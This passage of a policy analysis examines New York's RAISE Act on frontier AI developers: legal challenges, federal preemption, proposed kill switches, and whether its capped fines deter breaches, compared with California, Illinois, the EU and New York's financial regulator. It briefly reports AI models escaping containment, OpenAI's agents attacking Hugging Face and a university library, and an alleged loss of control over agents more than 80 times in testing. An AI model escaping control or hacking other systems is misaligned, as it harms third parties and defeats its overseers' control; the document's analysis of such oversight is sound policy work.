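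Hochul took a similar objection seriously when she vetoed a bill in November that would have made AI platforms warn users about possible errors, as Campbell reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She wrote that the bill "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges", partly because it covered artistic content that isn't meant to be factual. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had also raised constitutional objections. Developers could cite the veto, but it wouldn't help them much, because that bill would have put a standard warning on every kind of generative AI, whereas the RAISE Act requires a few companies to describe their own practices in their own words.

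A developer ordered to take a model offline could also claim that the model's answers are protected speech. Courts have not settled whether they are. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

### The interstate commerce objection

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts infer from this that a state law may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than its local benefits justify. A developer in San Francisco would argue that it cannot maintain a separate safety program for New Yorkers, so New York is in effect regulating how the company builds models in California.

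The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, which affected farms in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how out-of-state companies operate. The RAISE Act applies equally to companies inside and outside New York, and it excludes models with no connection to the state.

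The Act's exemption for universities gives developers a small ground for challenge. The June 2025 bill exempted accredited colleges and universities generally, while the amended Act exempts only those "in New York State", along with the state's own Empire AI consortium. A university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model could argue that New York favors its local rivals. A commercial developer would find it harder to show that the exemption hurt it, and a court could fix the problem by extending the exemption to every university.

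Developers can also argue that separate state laws together impose a heavy burden. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a law on frontier models. But all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so a developer can reuse much of its compliance work. The argument would be stronger if states imposed conflicting rules.

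### Federal preemption

*Preemption* means that a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. President Trump's December 2025 executive order cannot preempt state laws by itself, because a president can't repeal them by order. In it, Trump announced an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws "inconsistent" with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Spangler. To win, the task force would have to show that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It would probably have to rely on the same speech and commerce arguments against the RAISE Act that developers can make.

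The Justice Department can also support a company's lawsuit. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department filed a statement of interest backing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Minnesota law that bans AI tools that make fake nude images. A department willing to oppose that ban might well support a challenge to New York's law. But the department's support does not change the legal test, and a judge can disregard it.

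In July 2026 the administration also issued a proposal aimed at state AI laws over ideology (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The proposal singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed. The RAISE Act doesn't regulate discrimination or a model's opinions, so that complaint doesn't fit it well. But in November the Justice Department set up another task force, to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). Its stated purpose is to police misuse of AI, so it could even work with New York in some cases.

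Congress is the greater threat to the Act because it can override state law directly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as one of a growing number of federal proposals. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks themselves.

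That wording would probably suspend most of the RAISE Act. It might not affect sections 63(12) and 349, because they apply to all businesses and do not target AI. The attorney general could then still sue a developer for lying about its safety tests, but she could no longer use a developer's failure to follow its framework or a late incident report as the illegal act.

A Senate proposal would override state AI laws and let the federal government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, a stronger power than New York ever had. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge the block in federal court. By mid-September, the senators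 had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

If that bill passed, New York would lose its law, but its residents might be better protected, because a federal body that can block a release could do more about a dangerous model than a state that can only seek fines. The outcome would be worse if Congress kept the override but dropped the blocking power. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, although she thinks the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

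### The governor's "kill switch"

In September, Hochul suggested a kill switch that would let AI companies or the government turn off a model in an emergency (Edwards, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, 2026). Even the June 2025 bill did not require one, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted at the time.

The phrase covers both the technical ability to shut a model down quickly, which the developer would have to build and test, and the legal authority to order a shutdown. OpenAI's September incident, in which the automatic stop failed, showed why the technical ability matters. But a working switch would not help the state if the company refused to use it and no official could order the company to do so.

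A federal bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a covered system, Spangler reports. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

New York would almost certainly need a new statute to make a developer stop. DIGIT could probably adopt a rule requiring developers to disclose whether they can shut a model down and how long it would take. It could not easily require them to build that capability, and nothing in the Act would let it shut a model down.

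At least two bills would go beyond the current Act. The TERMINATOR Act would build on the state's AI safeguards in several significant ways, according to *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (Clark, 2026). RAISE Act 2.0, which provides for court orders, is closer to a legal kill switch. StateScoop reports that it would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, so a well-funded laboratory would be covered even if it had no products. The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee in early November, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

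Any of these powers would work best on models that run on the developer's own computers. A developer can switch off such a model for everyone, or block users in New York while it carries out a court's order. Nobody can turn off copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so the state would have to act before release, which the amended Act gives it no power to do.

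## Are the fines large enough to change a developer's behaviour?

The amended Act authorizes only financial penalties, so its effect depends heavily on whether developers find them worth avoiding. The penalties are probably large enough to make developers register, publish their documents and file routine reports, because these duties cost little, but they are probably too small to stop a big developer from violating its framework to release an important model sooner. The maximum for a first violation equals about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

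An enforcement case can cost a company much more than the fine, through bad publicity, a lower share price or lawsuits under other laws. But studies of other industries suggest that a company's reputation suffers most when it harms its own customers or investors, and a catastrophe caused by an AI model might mostly harm people who are neither.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard test in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. A fine therefore deters when

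p × F > G

where p is the chance that the state catches and penalizes the company, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose a developer's framework promises an outside evaluation that would cost $300,000. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to the state's online copy of section 1427 (New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026). Even the maximum fine would deter the developer from skipping the evaluation only if it saw more than a 30% chance of having to pay. At a 50% chance, the expected fine is $500,000, so the evaluation costs less. At a 10% chance, the expected fine is $100,000, so the developer saves money by breaking its promise.

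If the evaluation would also delay a release and cost the developer $5 million in lost business, a $1 million fine could not deter the breach, even if the developer were certain to pay it. With a 10% chance of a penalty, the fine would have to exceed $50 million. The $10 million maximum in New York's earlier text, which Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) still displays, would have deterred the breach only if the chance of a penalty were above 50%.

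A single decision can lead to more than one violation. A developer that skips the evaluation and then publicly claims to have done it could owe up to $4 million if a court treats the false statement as a "subsequent" violation. That is still less than the $5 million gain, and a court may order far less than the maximum.

The attorney general might seek to make the developer give up its profits under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, but breaking the law could still be profitable. If the developer saw a 50% chance of having to hand over the $5 million gain and pay a $1 million fine, its expected cost would be $3 million. It would still expect to profit unless that chance exceeded 83%.

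Becker noted that raising a fine costs the government almost nothing, while catching more offenders requires investigators and courts. In his model, the cheapest policy is often a very large fine that the state rarely imposes. The Act caps the fine, so New York can't adopt that policy and has to catch and penalize developers more often if it wants to deter more breaches.

### The fines compared with revenue

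The table shows how long a developer takes to earn the amount of the maximum fines. The Alphabet figure comes from the company's annual results for 2025. OpenAI is privately held, so its figure comes from press reports.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the Act's threshold | $500 million | $1.37 million | 18 hours | 2.2 days |
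| Hypothetical larger developer | $10 billion | $27 million | 53 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $13 billion | $36 million | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| Alphabet, 2025 | About $403 billion | $1.1 billion | 78 seconds | 4 minutes |

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the penalty for failing to register at $1,000 a day, an amount OpenAI earned every 2.4 seconds.

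Comparing the fines with revenue mainly shows that big developers can afford them. Becker's condition depends on the gain from the breach, not on revenue. Alphabet could easily pay $1 million for leaving a model's release date out of a transparency report, but it would gain nothing by leaving the date out, so even a small chance of a fine is a reason to include it. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, too, which its AI safety decisions affect only indirectly.

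A developer gains most from a breach that lets it release a model earlier. In 2025, OpenAI took in about $250 million a week. If a new model raised that by 2%, releasing it a week sooner would bring in $5 million, five times the maximum fine for a first violation. A developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week, so the same 2% would be worth $192,000. A 20% chance of a $1 million fine would outweigh that. The fines therefore put the most pressure on the smallest companies they apply to.

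The 2% is an illustration. The cost of running the model would reduce the gain, while winning customers who would otherwise have signed long contracts with a competitor would increase it. But for a large developer, a $1 million fine would exceed the cost of delaying an important model by a week only if the model were worth very little.

Concealing an incident is different, because the gain is hard to estimate and the chance of getting caught may be very low. KQED noted in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no escapes, or they may have had some and not disclosed them.

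### Does the size of the fine matter more than the chance of paying it?

In Becker's formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of a penalty. Criminologists mostly find that the chance matters more. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is much stronger than the evidence that severity does. But most of that research concerns ordinary crimes by individuals, and a developer has lawyers who can estimate both the fine and the chance of a penalty before it acts.

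In at least one experiment on compliance with regulations, however, raising the fine reduced violations more than an equivalent increase in the chance of inspection did. Lana Friesen (2012) gave laboratory volunteers repeated chances to break a rule for money, and varied both the fine and the chance of inspection. The volunteers knew the exact odds of inspection, but a developer deciding whether to skip an evaluation would not.

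Evidence from real companies suggests that fines work partly by showing that the regulator is willing to impose them. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution from more than 200 pulp and paper mills in the United States. In the year after a state fined a mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. The other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

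This is encouraging for New York, because only a handful of developers are subject to the fines and all of them will follow the first case closely. Even a modest penalty could persuade the others that the attorney general takes the Act seriously. However, the mills had to report their discharges every month as numbers that a regulator could compare with a legal limit, and a developer's promise to "assess" a risk is much harder to check.

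Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) used random audits in a sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers to study how checking affects tax evasion. People hardly ever evaded tax on income that an employer or bank had also reported, but evaded a substantial amount on income that only they reported. Letters threatening an audit led people to declare more. Under the amended Act, developers report on themselves, and no outside party has to confirm what they write.

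A small fine can also lead people to do more of what it punishes. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centers in Israel where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, and late pickups there roughly doubled. They stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra childcare and stopped feeling guilty about keeping the staff waiting.

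Something similar could happen inside a developer. An employee who wants to delay a release can now argue that the company promised the public an evaluation. That argument becomes less persuasive if managers come to see the promise as something they can break for $1 million. The comparison is imperfect because a court judgment for breaking a safety law carries more shame than a $3 charge at a day-care center. Still, this risk is a reason for the attorney general to seek commitments about future conduct as well as money.

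### California, Illinois and the European Union

New York's maximum fines are typical for an American state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York all set a maximum of $1 million for an initial violation. California's law, SB 53, keeps the same maximum for later violations, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The European Union's AI Act instead sets its maximum as a share of the developer's revenue.

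| | New York | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum, later violations | $3 million | $1 million | $3 million | The same |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but regulators can evaluate a model themselves |
| Regulator can order a model off the market | No | No | No | Yes |
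| Start | January 2027 | January 2026 | Registration in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

Illinois followed New York closely in setting its fines. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, a court can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The state's emergency management agency can add $1,000 a day if a developer fails to register.

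But Illinois did much more to raise p, the chance of a penalty. Developers there must send incident reports to the attorney general as well as to the agency. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted versions of their published documents. Failing to commission the audit is a violation. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the framework requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. If these measures raised the chance of a penalty to 50% in Illinois, compared with 10% in New York, a $1 million fine in Illinois would deter as well as a $5 million fine in New York.

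New York could benefit from these audits too. A developer will probably use the same framework in every state, and New York's attorney general will be able to read the published reports. If an Illinois audit finds that a developer skipped an evaluation, she will know what to ask for in a subpoena. The value of the reports will depend on how much developers redact and how willing auditors are to challenge a client that pays them.

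A developer that breaks the same promise in all three states could be fined in each. Once the Illinois framework rules take effect, those fines could total up to $3 million for a first violation and up to $7 million for a later one. Even $7 million is only about five hours of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

In the European Union, the fine can be large enough to matter to any developer. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine a provider of general-purpose AI models for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $390 million for OpenAI and $12 billion for Alphabet. A 2% chance of a $390 million fine has an expected cost of $7.8 million, more than the $5 million gain in the example. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it could not impose the maximum for a minor breach.

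The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to provide information or access to a model, which DIGIT cannot do. The Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties did. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to judge how the Commission will use its power to fine, because a case completed within the first four months would be unusually fast.

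A developer with one worldwide safety program might keep its promises in New York because it fears a fine in Europe, but only where the two laws overlap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A developer could still break a promise in its New York framework without breaking European law.

### California's first year

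The best evidence of how a law like New York's works in practice comes from California, where SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. By early December, the state had received public allegations of violations and had sued OpenAI under other laws, but no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known.

The first allegation came in February from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The group claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the group believes OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model. The attorney general's office told the magazine that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but did not announce a case under SB 53.

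In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three more breaches, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. It had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

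If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted three violations, California could seek up to $3 million. New York could seek up to $7 million for the same conduct, or $3 million if the higher maximum applies only after an earlier judgment. Publishing the tiers would presumably have been a small burden on OpenAI, unless the assessments would have delayed a release or led to an embarrassing rating.

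An outside group noticed the missing tiers by reading OpenAI's published documents, so this kind of failure is easy to detect. Turning an accusation into a penalty is harder. When a breach isn't publicly visible, a regulator may struggle even to find out what went wrong.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and California decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, has called this gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

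California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, a state with a formal investigation and subpoenas still could not get the details of most incidents within two months.

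The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). SB 53 provides neither remedy. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

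California's unfair competition law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, but a court may find a very large number of violations. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts penalized Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each misleading communication. In 2022 an appeals court upheld the penalties, about $302 million in total, under that law and a related one on false advertising. New York's law on deceptive practices allows up to $5,000 per violation, so 200 violations would reach the RAISE Act's $1 million maximum. If a developer makes a false safety claim to many customers, the deceptive practices law could produce a much larger penalty than the RAISE Act.

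A lack of interest does not explain the lack of penalties under SB 53. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that in February Bonta was already building an AI accountability program. In September he called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Federal regulators may add to the pressure. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, would probably escalate an investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

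A transparency law can also be judged by the evidence it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies. On this view, the fine only has to make developers disclose what they know, which usually costs less than changing a release. This is a fair defense of a small fine for failing to publish a document, but it is less convincing when the document is embarrassing, because a developer could gain a lot by withholding a bad test result.

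### Why smaller fines work for the financial regulator

DFS, the department that contains DIGIT, has enforced a cybersecurity rule against banks, insurers and other financial companies since 2017. Many of its settlements are no larger than the RAISE Act's maximums for a few violations:

- In 2021, Residential Mortgage Services, a mortgage lender, agreed to pay $1.5 million. DFS examiners had discovered a data breach that the company had never reported.
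- In 2022, the cruise company Carnival agreed to pay $5 million after four security incidents, including two ransomware attacks. DFS regulated it because it sold insurance to passengers.
- In 2025, PayPal agreed to pay $2 million after attackers got access to customers' Social Security numbers. PayPal's revenue in 2024 was almost $32 billion, so it earned that sum in about half an hour.

PayPal could afford this fine as easily as OpenAI could afford one under the RAISE Act. Yet financial companies generally take DFS's rule seriously, probably mainly because DFS has other powers over them.

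The mortgage lender hid a breach, and DFS found it during a routine examination. DIGIT could not find an AI developer's hidden incident this way, because it has no right to examine the developer's records.

DFS also requires each company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security to certify every year that the company materially complied with the rule, or to admit where it did not. A false certification is a further violation, and having to sign gives both people a personal reason to ask questions first. The amended Act requires no equivalent certification for a frontier AI framework.

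DFS's most important power is its control over a company's license. Carnival agreed to surrender its New York insurance licenses as part of its settlement. Insurance was a side business for the cruise company, but a bank or an insurer that lost its license could no longer operate in the state. DFS can settle for a few million dollars because the company knows DFS could take its license instead. Under state banking law, DFS can also charge some penalties by the day, up to $75,000 a day for a knowing and willful violation.

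DFS has these powers, so its success with small fines is a poor guide to how well they will work for the attorney general's office, since a developer that pays $1 million for violating its framework keeps the right to operate.

### Can a small fine work in other ways?

A company's lawyers usually worry about more than the fine itself. The attorney general would announce a RAISE Act lawsuit, and customers, investors and employees would hear about it. If a $1 million fine caused a 1% fall in the market value of a $1 trillion company, its shareholders would lose $10 billion.

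Economists have tried to measure such losses by how much a company's share price falls when a regulator announces a penalty. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) studied penalties imposed by financial regulators in the United Kingdom and found that the company's value fell, on average, by almost nine times the financial penalty. But it fell only when the misconduct had harmed people who dealt with the company, such as customers and investors. When the misconduct had harmed third parties, the share price may even have risen slightly.

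Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found a similar result for environmental violations by American companies. Share prices fell by about as much as the fines and other legal costs, so there was no sign of an additional loss from damage to reputation. Customers may keep buying from a company when its pollution harms other people.

This suggests that publicity will deter some breaches by frontier AI developers much better than others. A business that uses a developer's model to handle confidential files has a strong reason to leave if the developer lied about its security. It has less reason to leave if the developer skipped a test for biological weapons risk, because it probably gains from getting a better model sooner and would bear only a tiny share of the risk. The Act mainly addresses dangers of this second kind, where a customer's own share of the risk is small.

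AI may be an exception, because the public is already worried about it and a developer has more to lose from appearing reckless than a paper mill does. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that after the Hugging Face attack it published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior. No state had fined it by then. However, the California complaint alleges that other attacks by OpenAI's agents came to light afterwards, so publicity alone does not seem to have solved the problem.

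Shareholders may also have a claim under federal securities law if a company misleads them about something important and its share price falls when the truth comes out. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million, 350 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation, to settle a suit claiming that it had hidden a security flaw in its Google+ social network. A developer that falsely told investors it was following its framework could face a similar claim, and investors in private companies can sue for fraud too. But shareholders must have lost money to sue, and they can recover little if the share price hardly moves when a developer admits skipping an evaluation.

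People harmed by a model can't sue under the RAISE Act itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's and Illinois's laws expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, while California's does not. Victims can still sue for ordinary negligence, and they would want to show the jury that the developer broke its own published safety framework. The developer would cite *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), in which New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. The victims would answer that the Act makes following the framework a legal duty. No court has decided the question.

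Private groups are already suing AI developers under other laws. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies partly on news reports of incidents, including an agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library. Documents that developers publish under the RAISE Act could give such suits better evidence, because a framework records what the company knew about a risk and what it promised to do.

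The attorney general has some leverage that does not depend on the size of the fine. If she proves in court that a developer broke its framework, victims and investors may be able to rely on that finding in their own cases. A developer facing $500 million in private claims would have good reason to avoid such a judgment, and might accept an outside evaluator or pay more than the likely fine to settle without admitting a violation. This leverage is weakest before anyone has been hurt, because there are few private claims at that stage, though that is also when an evaluation could do the most good.
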